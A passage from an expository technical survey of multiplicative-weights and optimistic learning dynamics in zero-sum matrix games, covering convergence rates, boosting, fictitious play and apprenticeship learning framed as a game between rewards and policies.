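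The regrets account for this error. Over a cycle, the hider's average regret is 0.2649 − 0.25, or 0.01486 when computed from unrounded values. The seeker's is −0.00631, which is negative because the seeker adapts every round and so does better than any fixed search. Their sum is 0.00855, which is the duality gap. Each player's strategies have to be averaged separately. If both players used their average strategies, the hider's loss would be exactly 0.25, not the 0.2649 it averaged during play.

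More rounds do not remove the error. Counting the two opening rounds, the gap is 0.0120 after 102 rounds and 0.0089 after 1,002, and it levels off at 0.0085. The remaining error comes from η. The seeker searches the first place as soon as the ratio exceeds 1/3. That search lowers the ratio's logarithm by η, while each later search raises it by only η/3, so the logarithm averages between η/6 and η/2 below its equilibrium value. This keeps the hider's average below 1/4. For small η, the hider's excess loss is between about η/96 and η/32. With η = 0.1, the cycle has the same form, the hider's average is 0.2467, and the worst-case loss is 0.2511.

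For η = 0.5, the general bound allows an error of η/8 = 0.0625 however long the game lasts, which is seven times the actual error. In this game, the hider does better by keeping the best single strategy than by keeping the average. The best one, 0.2375 in the last row of the cycle, loses at most 0.2542.

### Games with too many columns to list

The number of columns appears nowhere in T = ln n / (2ε²), and the algorithm never reads the whole matrix. Each round it needs two things:

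1. a routine that takes pₜ and returns a best-response column;
2. the n losses in that column, one for each row.

The update then takes work proportional to n. Some column is always a best response, so the routine never has to return a mixture. q̄ consists of the columns it returned, weighted by how often it returned each. Freund and Schapire note that q̄ is therefore sparse, with at most T columns. In a game with 100 rows and accuracy 0.05, about 920 columns are enough for a nearly optimal strategy, even if the matrix has 10⁶⁰ columns.

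Freund and Schapire used this to explain boosting, which turns a weak method for learning classifiers into an accurate one. Each row is a training example and each column a possible classifier. The row player's loss is 1 if the classifier labels the example correctly and 0 otherwise, so multiplicative weights shifts probability towards the examples that recent classifiers got wrong. Because there are too many classifiers to list, the algorithm passes the current weights to a "weak learner", which only has to return a classifier whose weighted accuracy on the examples is at least 1/2 + γ, for some fixed γ > 0.

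The row player's average loss is at least 1/2 + γ, so the regret bound implies that, for each training example, at least a fraction 1/2 + γ − Δ of the classifiers are correct. Once Δ is below γ, this fraction is more than half, so a majority vote labels every training example correctly. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this takes about 350 rounds.

The best-response routine in the general theorem need not be exact, just as the weak learner need not find the best classifier. If the routine always returns a column within δ of the best one, the column player's average regret is at most δ, and the gap grows by at most δ. This matters in learning from demonstrations, where the columns are policies and the best-response routine is a planner that may be approximate.

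### Linear programming

A linear program can solve the row player's problem directly. Minimise z over the probabilities p and the number z, subject to

Σᵢ pᵢ M(i, j) ≤ z for every column j.

In the hiding game the constraints are a ≤ z and (1 − a)/3 ≤ z, and the exact solution is a = z = 1/4. The column player's problem is the dual program, so a solver can find both strategies together.

For a matrix of moderate size, solving the linear program directly is usually the better choice. The number of rounds multiplicative weights needs grows as 1/ε², so an accuracy of one in a million takes over 500 billion rounds even with three rows. Kornowski and Shamir (2024) describe the trade-off in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*. Interior-point methods, a standard way to solve linear programs, need a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but also grows as a power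 of the matrix's dimensions. With multiplicative weights, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the matrix's size.

With 10⁶⁰ columns, the linear program has 10⁶⁰ constraints. A solver can start with a few of them and use a best-response routine to find others that its current solution violates. But it then has to solve a larger linear program after each addition, whereas multiplicative weights does one multiplication per row at each step.

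### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, both players follow the leader, each best-responding to the opponent's average strategy so far. The method has no learning rate to tune. It also stores no weights, so it can be used even when both players have too many options to list, provided each has a best-response routine. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, notes that this is why researchers have extended it to games with many successive moves and to neural networks.

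Following the leader is not a no-regret algorithm, so the theorem on average regrets does not imply convergence. But Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players follow the leader, their average strategies converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players break ties in the same way, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. Every round is a tie, and the averages slowly approach uniform as the runs lengthen. After 900 rounds each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 and scissors 320. The gap is 0.022, less than half the regret bound for two multiplicative weights players after the same number of rounds.

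In that game the gap shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it does so in every zero-sum game. The proven upper bound on the gap was far weaker, t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for an m-by-n matrix. In 2014 Daskalakis and Pan showed that the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) for an n-by-n identity matrix, but only if an adversary settles every tie between best responses. Wang refuted the conjecture without adversarial tie-breaking, using a 10-by-10 game in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

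Wang's game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play stays in one copy for about t^(2/3) rounds and then moves to the next. The payoffs between copies cancel the progress already made, as if play had restarted. Each visit adds about t^(1/3) to the largest cumulative payoff. After about t^(1/3) visits the total is about t^(2/3), and dividing by t gives a rate of about t^(-1/3).

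In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) go further by constructing, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. They checked the construction in the proof language Lean. With 76 actions per player (k = 8), the rate is t^(−1/8), so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds, whereas halving the guaranteed gap of multiplicative weights takes four times as many. It remains open which properties of a matrix ensure Karlin's rate.

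### The fastest known methods

Researchers usually compare algorithms for large matrix games by counting matrix-vector queries. Each query takes a pair of strategies and returns the expected loss of every row and the expected gain of every column. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) reports that plain multiplicative weights needs about 1/ε² queries. Nemirovski's mirror prox and Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, both two decades old, need about 1/ε, as do the optimistic updates explained in the next section.

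Daskalakis and colleagues showed that average regret cannot in general fall faster than 1/T, so no method that works by keeping regret low can do better than order 1/ε queries. The 2025 algorithm avoids this limit by using queries to learn the matrix as well as to improve the strategies. It solves a series of easier games, each with a penalty for moving far from the current strategies. A query that brings little progress on one of these games must reveal something new about the matrix, which can happen only a limited number of times. This approach reduced the number of queries to about ε^(−8/9). Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) then reduced it to ε^(−2/3) in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*. Kornowski and Shamir proved that, when the matrix is large enough, no deterministic algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

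| Method | Queries, up to logarithmic factors | At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplicative weights | 1/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Mirror prox, accelerated gradient, optimistic updates | 1/ε | 1,000 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025 | ε^(−8/9) | 464 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2026 | ε^(−2/3) | 100 |
| Lower bound for deterministic methods | ε^(−2/3) | 100 |

An algorithm that makes fewer queries does not necessarily run faster. Karmarkar and colleagues say that their results bring no immediate improvement in running time or memory, since the algorithm does much other work between queries. Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2023) aimed to reduce total running time in *A Whole New Ball Game*. Their method finds a near-optimal strategy for a player with d options against an opponent with n in time of order n(d/ε)^(2/3) + nd + d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With d =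 100,000, n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001, this expression is about four times the number of entries in the matrix. Plain multiplicative weights with a best-responding opponent would go through all the entries about a million times.

For a matrix that fits in memory, plain multiplicative weights is much slower than the best methods. The comparison changes when there are too many columns to list, because every faster method in the table multiplies the matrix from both sides, and one of those products has an entry for every column. Multiplicative weights can instead use a best-response routine, which returns a single column.

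Kornowski and Shamir prove a lower bound under this restriction for the problem of finding a linear separator, a vector w that has a positive product with every data point. The margin γ is the smallest of these products for the best w. In one version, the absolute values in w sum to at most 1, which makes w almost a mixed strategy, and the data points take the place of the columns. If each query of a vector w returns only one data point and the products of w with all the data points, a deterministic algorithm needs about 1/γ² queries in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplicative weights with a best-response routine has the same dependence on accuracy, so a deterministic algorithm can improve on it only by exploiting further structure in the columns.

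## Why the strategies circle the equilibrium, and how optimistic updates help

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The column player wins 1 if the coins match and the row player wins 1 if they differ, so the row player's loss matrix is M = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. At the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

Let a and b be the row and column players' probabilities of heads. The row player's expected loss is 2b − 1 from heads and 1 − 2b from tails. Multiplicative weights therefore multiplies the row player's odds of heads, a/(1 − a), by exp(−2η(2b − 1)), and the column player's odds by exp(2η(2a − 1)). If both players start at 0.6 with η = 0.5, the row player's odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(−0.2) ≈ 1.228, and the column player's rise to about 1.832. The new probabilities of heads are about 0.551 and 0.647.

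The KL divergence of the players' strategies from equilibrium, summed over both players, has risen from 0.041 at the start to 0.050. One round later, the probabilities are 0.478 and 0.670, and the divergence is 0.062. The row player keeps moving away from the side the column player favours, and the column player keeps following, so their strategies spiral outward around the equilibrium. By round 15 they have almost completed one turn. The probabilities are then 0.872 and 0.732, the divergence is 0.52, and the duality gap has risen from 0.4 to 1.21.

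The averages do much better. Over the first 14 rounds they are 0.521 and 0.446, with a gap of only 0.15. Taking logarithms of the row player's updates and adding them up shows how both things can happen at once:

ln(row odds in round 1) − ln(row odds in round T + 1) = 4ηT (b̄ − 1/2).

The left-hand side is how far the row player's log-odds have moved, and b̄ is the column player's average. If the log-odds move by much less than T, then b̄ is close to 1/2. The averages therefore converge even if the strategies drift to the edge, where the log-odds are infinite, as long as the drift is slow enough.

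### Why the distance grows

Let (p∗, q∗) be an equilibrium in which every option has positive probability, which is called an interior equilibrium. From the update formula, one round changes the row player's divergence by

KL(p∗‖pₜ₊₁) − KL(p∗‖pₜ) = η p∗·ℓₜ + ln Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(−ηℓₜ(i)).

The logarithm is at least −η pₜ·ℓₜ, and for small η the excess is about η²/2 times the variance of the losses under pₜ. The column player's divergence changes in the same way, with gains in place of losses. Adding the two players' changes, the terms in η come to

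η (p∗ᵀMqₜ − pₜᵀMq∗).

Against an interior equilibrium strategy, all of the opponent's options do equally well, so both products equal the value of the game and the terms cancel. Only the variances remain:

change in total divergence ≈ (η²/2) × (variance of the row player's losses + variance of the column player's gains).

This can't be negative. In the first round of matching pennies, each variance is 0.0384, so the predicted increase is 0.0096. The actual increase, before rounding, is also 0.0096.

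Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play therefore moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary, where some probabilities are zero. The result also holds when the players use different learning rates, or learning rates that fall over time. If no equilibrium is interior, the probabilities of options that no equilibrium uses first fall towards zero, and play then moves away from equilibrium among the remaining options. Multiplicative weights does converge if the only equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies, because each player then has only one option left.

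Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved the same drift for constant learning rates. In the continuous-time version of the rule, the divergence stays constant and play keeps returning close to where it started. Any positive η adds second-order errors that all push play outwards. But when the equilibrium is unique and interior and η is small enough, play doesn't settle at the boundary, because at least two of the probabilities fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover above a fixed level infinitely often.

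### The optimistic update

The optimistic multiplicative weights update, or OMWU, replaces the latest loss with a guess at the next one:

pₜ₊₁(i) = pₜ(i) · exp(−η(2ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ₋₁(i))) / (the sum of the same expression over all options).

The guess assumes that the loss will change by as much as it did last time, since 2ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ = ℓₜ + (ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁). The column player does the same with gains and a plus sign. In the first round there is no earlier loss, so the players set ℓ₀ = ℓ₁ and make an ordinary update. From the same start, with η = 0.5, the two rules give:

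| Round | Heads under MW (row, column) | Divergence | Heads under OMWU (row, column) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600, 0.600 | 0.041 | 0.600, 0.600 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.551, 0.647 | 0.050 | 0.551, 0.647 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.478, 0.670 | 0.062 | 0.455, 0.648 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.395, 0.660 | 0.077 | 0.382, 0.581 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.321, 0.611 | 0.094 | 0.376, 0.486 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.275, 0.524 | 0.115 | 0.428, 0.422 | 0.023 |
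| 7 | 0.265, 0.412 | 0.140 | 0.499, 0.412 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.301, 0.305 | 0.169 | 0.548, 0.446 | 0.010 |

The column player's update into round 3 shows the difference. The gain from heads had fallen from 0.2 to 0.102 as the row player shifted towards tails. Because the gain is still positive, multiplicative weights raises the column player's probability of heads from 0.647 to 0.670. OMWU extrapolates the gain to 0.005 and barely changes the probability. The row player's probability of heads falls below 1/2 in that round, so putting more probability on heads would have been a mistake.

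The two players' log-odds can be plotted as a point in the plane, with the equilibrium at the centre. Near the equilibrium, multiplicative weights moves the point at a right angle to the line from the centre, by η times its distance from the centre. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + η². If the players could use the next round's losses instead, the step would be at a right angle to the line from the centre to the new point, and the squared distance would shrink by the same factor. The next losses depend on strategies that neither player has chosen yet, so OMWU approximates this step by extrapolation. For small η, its squared distance is eventually multiplied by about 1 − η² per round. With η = 0.1, the factors are 1.01 for multiplicative weights and 0.99 for OMWU. The approximation fails when the steps are too long. In matching pennies, OMWU also spirals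 outwards near the equilibrium if η is above about 0.58.

In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) make this comparison rigorous for harmonic games, which include every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. They also show that plain multiplicative weights moves away from such an equilibrium at a geometric rate while it is within any fixed divergence of it.

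### Averages that converge at rate 1/T

Prediction also speeds up the averages. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, restate a regret bound for OMWU that depends on how much the losses change:

Regret(T) ≤ ln(n)/η + η Σₜ ‖ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁‖²_max − (1/4η) Σₜ ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖₁².

Here ‖·‖_max is the largest absolute entry and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute entries. The middle term is the amount that wrong guesses add to the bound. The last term lowers the bound when the learner's own strategy moves, and the usual analysis of multiplicative weights drops it.

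In a game with losses between −1 and 1, the row player's losses change by no more than the column player's strategy does, and vice versa. So when the two bounds are added, each player's cost of wrong guesses is at most 4η² times the other player's credit. If η is at most 1/2, the credits cover the costs, and the total regret is at most (ln n + ln m)/η, however long the game lasts. The duality gap of the average strategies is the total regret divided by T, so

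gap(p̄, q̄) ≤ (ln n + ln m)/(ηT).

For rock-paper-scissors with η = 1/2, optimistic updates take about 440 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01, compared with 22,000 under the bound for plain multiplicative weights.

The faster rate depends on both players using the rule. If an opponent switches abruptly every round, the guesses are wrong every round, and the regret they add can grow in proportion to ηT. To guard against such an opponent, a player has to lower η to order 1/√T, which brings regret back to order √(T ln n).

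### Convergence of the last iterate

In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved that the strategies themselves converge under OMWU if the game has a unique equilibrium, both players start from uniform strategies and η is small enough. In the first phase of the proof, the divergence from equilibrium falls by at least order η³ per round until play comes close to the equilibrium. After that, the update is a contraction, meaning that repeated rounds shrink the remaining distance to zero. The theorem gives no rate and does not specify how small η has to be. The uniqueness assumption holds with probability one for matrices with random entries, but it rules out games such as cutting and choosing a cake.

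Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) added a convergence rate in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*. If losses lie between −1 and 1, the equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8, the divergence eventually falls by at least a constant factor each round. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence because the number of correct digits grows linearly. The factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

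Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, later proved convergence without assuming a unique equilibrium, for both matrix games and smooth convex-concave problems. In a matrix game with losses between −1 and 1, the theorem applies for η below 1/3. The proof is difficult because OMWU can slow down either near an equilibrium or near the boundary, where multiplicative steps are small. With the help of ChatGPT, Orabona found the lemma that rules out stopping at a boundary point that is not an equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate, but the harmonic-games result of Lazarsfeld and colleagues gives a linear rate for any matrix game with an interior equilibrium, unique or not. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) reports a linear rate under the same condition, after an initial phase, for games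 it uses to train language models on human preferences.

### Why no rate holds for every game

A uniform rate is a bound that depends only on the number of rounds and the size of the matrix, not on its entries. A user who doesn't know the equilibrium would need a bound of this kind to decide when to stop. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved that the last iterate of OMWU has none, even in games with two options per player. Their example has the loss matrix

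[[1/2 + δ, 1/2], [0, 1]],

where δ is a small positive number. At equilibrium, the row player plays row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), or 99% for δ = 0.01, and the column player mixes almost evenly. From a uniform start, play goes through three stages:

1. Column 2 is much better for the column player, who moves there. Row 2 then costs the row player almost 1 per round and row 1 costs about 1/2, so the row player moves to row 1.
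2. Against row 1, column 1 is better for the column player, but only by δ per round. The column player takes on the order of 1/δ rounds to come back, and all this time row 1 builds up a lead over row 2 in total loss.
3. Once the column player passes the equilibrium, row 2 becomes the better row. But the row player's probabilities depend on total losses, and row 1 has a large lead to lose first. The row player therefore stays at row 1 while the column player moves well past the equilibrium, and the duality gap rises to a constant that doesn't shrink with δ.

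The cycle then repeats on a smaller scale, and play eventually converges. But for any number of rounds T, there is a δ for which the gap is still large at round T. In the paper's simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of row 2 fell below e⁻⁵⁰, and tracking it required 1,000 digits of precision.

Optimistic gradient descent ascent, which uses additive steps with the same kind of prediction, does have a uniform rate. Its last iterate has a gap of order 1/√T, with a constant that grows as a power of the number of options. When an additive step would make a probability negative, the method sets it to zero and discards the excess, so no long lead builds up. Cai and colleagues tested this explanation with a version that keeps total losses and applies the same Euclidean penalty to them. That version was also slow, so the exponential form of OMWU is not the cause. They see the same pattern in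 programs that solve poker-like games, where a variant of the regret matching algorithm that discards negative totals performs far better in practice than the original, despite similar regret guarantees.

### Energy and the smallest equilibrium probability

Lower bounds for one family of games do not say which features of a game make OMWU slow. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, answered this in May 2026 for games with a unique interior equilibrium. They track the logarithms of the weights and define an energy, the sum over both players of ln Σᵢ exp(log-weight of option i). Along the path of play, a change in energy equals the change in divergence from equilibrium. Under plain multiplicative weights the energy never falls. Under OMWU with a small enough η, it falls every round by an amount between

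(η²/20) × V and (5η²/4) × V,

where V is the variance of the row player's losses plus the variance of the column player's gains, each under the player's current strategy. These are the variances that push plain multiplicative weights outwards.

If one option has almost all of a player's probability, that player's variance is close to zero, whatever the losses are. Near a corner, where this is true of both players, the energy hardly falls even if the equilibrium is far away. Let δ now be the smallest probability that either player gives any option at equilibrium. When δ is small, play spends many rounds near the boundary. From a uniform start, the resulting bound is

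divergence after t rounds ≤ 2 × (initial divergence) × exp(−(η²σ²/20) · exp(−2(ln n + ln m)/δ) · t).

The constant σ measures how strongly the losses respond to a change in strategy, and a small σ can slow convergence on its own. The exponential in 1/δ is more serious. To prove that it is unavoidable, Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct 2×2 games in which the divergence falls no faster than exp(−40η² exp(−1/δ) t) from a range of starting points. If δ drops from 0.1 to 0.05, exp(−1/δ) drops from about 1/22,000 to about 1/485,000,000. Their upper bound also improves on that of Wei and colleagues by a factor of at least order exp(1/δ).

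The theorems require very small learning rates. For matching pennies the limit is 1/468, or about 0.002, but the worked example converged with a learning rate of 0.5. So the bounds are more useful for explaining which games are hard than for predicting how many rounds a well-tuned run will take.

A player may not need the last iterate if an earlier one was good. The best iterate is the strategy pair with the smallest duality gap so far, and the players can identify it by computing best responses each round. For 2×2 games with an interior equilibrium and a uniform start, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the best iterate's gap is at most of order √(ln T / T). This uniform rate improves on the previous best, T^(−1/6). They conjecture that it also holds for larger games.

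Strategies can have a small gap and still be far from equilibrium. In the hard game of Cai and colleagues with δ = 0.01, suppose the row player always plays row 1 and the column player plays column 1 with probability 0.1. The gap is only 0.009, although the column player's equilibrium probability for column 1 is 0.495. Even the best iterate has no uniform convergence rate in divergence, because for every T there is a 2×2 game in which the first T strategy pairs all have a divergence of at least 1/9.

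### Making the average the last iterate

Since the averages converge quickly in every game, the players could simply play them. The obstacle is feedback. If the opponent plays an average q̄ₜ, the row player observes Mq̄ₜ, but the learning rule needs Mqₜ, the losses against the opponent's unaveraged strategy. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that the row player can recover them, because losses are linear in the opponent's strategy:

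Mqₜ = t · Mq̄ₜ − (t − 1) · Mq̄ₜ₋₁.

Each player therefore runs a learning rule privately, plays the average of its outputs so far, recovers the missing losses and passes them to the rule. In matching pennies, the private strategies in round 2 are 0.551 and 0.647, so the players show heads with probabilities 0.576 and 0.623. The row player observes a loss of 0.247 for heads and computes 2 × 0.247 − 0.2 = 0.294, which is the loss for heads against the column player's private strategy of 0.647. By induction, the private strategies are the same as if the players had used the rule directly.

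With OMWU as the private rule, the last strategy pair has a gap of at most (ln n + ln m)/(ηT) for every T, in every zero-sum matrix game. Because this bound holds in every round, a player's total shortfall against the best option in each separate round grows only as ln T.

The reduction works only if payoffs are linear and every player follows it, since otherwise the recovered losses are not those of any private strategy. A player can guard against opponents who don't follow it by tracking regret and switching to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if regret grows faster than ln T. The reduction also assumes that players see the losses of all their options. With bandit feedback, they have to repeat each average many times to estimate these losses. The t-th average is played for about t⁴ rounds, so reaching it takes about t⁵ rounds, and a gap of order 1/t becomes T^(−1/5) after T total rounds.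 The best previous rates were T^(−1/8) with high probability and T^(−1/6) in expectation.

### Forward-looking multiplicative weights

Another approach computes a trial step instead of extrapolating. In forward-looking multiplicative weights, each player first updates with a large learning rate ξ, using the opponent's current strategy. The player then goes back to the starting point and updates with a small learning rate η, using the losses against the opponent's trial strategy:

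trial: p̂ₜ(i) ∝ pₜ₋₁(i) exp(−ξ (Mqₜ₋₁)(i)), then pₜ(i) ∝ pₜ₋₁(i) exp(−η (Mq̂ₜ)(i)).

The symbol ∝ means that the player rescales the results to sum to 1. If ξ = η, the method is Nemirovski's mirror prox. As ξ grows, the trial strategy approaches a best response, so each player prepares for the opponent's most damaging move.

In August 2026, Fasoulakis and colleagues gave the first convergence rates for this method, in two phases. From a uniform start in a game with n options per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the gap first falls geometrically, with a factor of 1 − η²/ln n per round, until it is at most (4 ln n + 6)η. This phase doesn't require a unique equilibrium. If η is chosen to suit a target accuracy ε, the last iterate reaches gap ε after order (1/ε²) ln(1/ε) rounds, with a constant that depends only on n. For rock-paper-scissors and ε = 0.01, their formula gives about 17 million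 rounds, compared with the 440 that suffice for the average under OMWU.

In the second phase, the gap keeps falling geometrically to zero, at a rate that depends on the game. This phase requires a unique equilibrium and ηξ < 1, while the first requires ξ to be larger than about 1/η². No single value of ξ satisfies both conditions, so ξ is lowered once play is close to equilibrium.

The method no longer protects a player against arbitrary opponents. Fasoulakis and colleagues show that, in matching pennies with a large ξ and a lopsided start, the row player's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds if trial steps count as play. In their experiments, the method generally matched optimistic gradient descent ascent and sometimes beat it, and they describe OMWU as uncompetitive in practice. It is not known whether any method can converge at a geometric rate that depends only on the size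 of the game.

### When the last iterate matters

The circling does no harm if the players return their average strategies, because the theorem on average regrets applies to those averages. Keeping a running average of n probabilities takes one addition per option per round. In the demonstration game, the reward player averages only one weight per feature. The policy player can store the policy from every round and return the average as a mixed policy.

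The problem arises when limits on storage or computation mean that only the last strategy can be kept. Wei and colleagues give the example of neural networks, which are usually too large to average. Averaging two networks' parameters also would not, in general, average their behaviour. The reduction of Cai, Luo and colleagues, in which players play the average, does not solve this because it requires the same running average. If the matching pennies run under plain multiplicative weights stopped at round 15, the last strategies would be 0.872 and 0.732, further from equilibrium than the 0.6 at which both players began.

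## Learning from demonstrations as a game between rewards and policies

Syed and Schapire based their game on an algorithm that Abbeel and Ng had published three years earlier. Both methods alternate between choosing a reward and finding the best policy for it. The earlier algorithm aims to match the expert, while the game lets the learner do better, because the two methods allow different sets of rewards.

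A small example with two features and four deterministic policies illustrates both. The feature expectations are normalised (multiplied by 1 − γ) so that each lies between 0 and 1.

| | A | B | C | D | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Feature 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

B has more of both features than the expert, and D has less of both. A and C each do well on one feature and badly on the other.

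### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm keeps a point μ̄, the feature expectations of the learner's current mixed policy, and moves it towards the expert's μ_E:

1. Start with any policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Set the reward weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, and stop if the length of w is at most ε.
3. Find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s) and compute its feature expectations μ.
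4. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line from μ̄ to μ, and go back to step 2.

Moving part of the way towards μ means following the new policy with some probability and the old mixture otherwise. The algorithm starts from D and runs as follows.

| Round | μ̄ | Distance to expert | w | Best policy for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.100, 0.100) | 0.424 | (0.300, 0.300) | B |
| 2 | (0.363, 0.429) | 0.047 | (0.037, −0.029) | A |
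| 3 | (0.403, 0.405) | 0.006 | (−0.003, −0.005) | D |

The distance shrinks because the new policy is optimal for w, so under w it is worth at least as much as the expert. Its feature expectations therefore lie at least as far along the direction of w as the expert's, and the line towards them passes closer to the expert than μ̄ does. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with k features, the distance (before normalising) falls to ε after at most order

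k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

rounds. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, simplified step 4 by setting μ̄ to the plain average of all the policies found so far, which also removes the logarithm from the bound.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised the projection algorithm as a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, which minimises a convex function by solving one linear problem per step. Here the function is the squared distance to μ_E, and the linear problem is the search for an optimal policy. They added "away steps", which reduce the probability of earlier policies that no longer help. With these steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), although the constant depends on k and γ.

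### Why matching the expert limits the learner

Feature matching guarantees that the learner's value is within ε of the expert's. The learner therefore does almost as well as the expert but, as Syed and Schapire point out, it can't do much better than the expert even when the expert is bad.

Round 3 of the example shows the effect of the upper limit. By then the learner's mixture is slightly better than the expert on both features, and the algorithm treats the surplus as an error. It chooses a reward with two negative weights. The best policy under that reward is D, which is the worst of the four on both features. Even before this correction, the mixture follows D in 32% of episodes, B in 61% and A in 7%.

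In one of Abbeel and Ng's driving tests, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy, so the algorithm copied the bad driving. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, concludes more generally that the method never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk that a linear function of the features can measure.

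This limit applies to the final mixture, but not to every individual policy. Abbeel and Ng's original "max-margin" version returns the whole list of policies it finds. For any reward with weights of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list is at most ε worse than the expert, and a person can inspect the list and choose. In the example, the list would include B, which beats the expert on both features. But choosing B requires someone who can judge policies, while the mixture needs no such person because it stays close to the expert. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents apprenticeship learning as feature matching.

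### The game matrix

Syed and Schapire require the reward weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. Fixing the sum is a minor restriction, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policies are better. Non-negativity is a substantive assumption, because it means that more of a feature is never worse, other things being equal.

The weights form a mixed strategy over features, where each pure strategy is a reward that counts a single feature. If the reward player draws one feature according to w and scores the learner on that feature alone, the expected score equals the weighted sum. The expert's actual reward need not be random.

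For feature i and policy j, the entry of the game matrix is the policy's feature expectation minus the expert's:

G(i, j) = μⱼ(i) − μ_E(i).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Feature 2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

If the policy player follows policy j with probability qⱼ, the mixed policy has feature expectations μ(q), and the reward player's loss is

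wᵀGq = w·μ(q) − w·μ_E.

Write d for the vector μ(q) − μ_E, the learner's advantage on each feature. The worst reward for the learner then depends on which weights are allowed:

- If w can be any vector of length at most 1, the worst w points in the opposite direction to d, and the payoff is −‖d‖₂. The policy player can do no better than d = 0, which is exact imitation.
- If w must be non-negative and sum to 1, the worst w puts all its weight on the smallest entry of d. The payoff is that entry, which can be positive.

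Zahavy and colleagues write both problems as the same max-min expression with different sets of weights. The projection algorithm solves the first.

### The value of the game

Let v∗ be the value of the game. By the minimax theorem,

v∗ = max_q min_w wᵀGq = min_w max_q wᵀGq.

The left-hand form is the largest advantage over the expert that a mixed policy can have on its worst feature. The right-hand form shows that v∗ ≥ 0. Once w is fixed, the policy player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. That policy is worth at least as much as the expert's under w, so the maximum is at least zero for every w. This is not obvious from the left-hand form, because the expert may randomise at every step, while the columns contain only deterministic policies.

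If v∗ is positive, the policy player has a mixed policy with at least v∗ more of every feature than the expert. That policy beats the expert by at least v∗ under every allowed reward, including the true one if the assumptions hold. The right-hand form shows that v∗ is also the smallest amount, over all allowed rewards, by which the expert falls short of the best policy for that reward. So v∗ is positive, and a guaranteed improvement exists, exactly when no allowed reward makes the expert optimal.

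Even when v∗ is zero, a learner can sometimes improve on the expert in some respects. Suppose an expert drives at top speed and crashes needlessly. No learner can go faster, so a reward that counts only speed keeps v∗ at zero, but a learner can match the expert's speed and crash less. Syed and Schapire's driving experiment, described in the next section, includes such a case.

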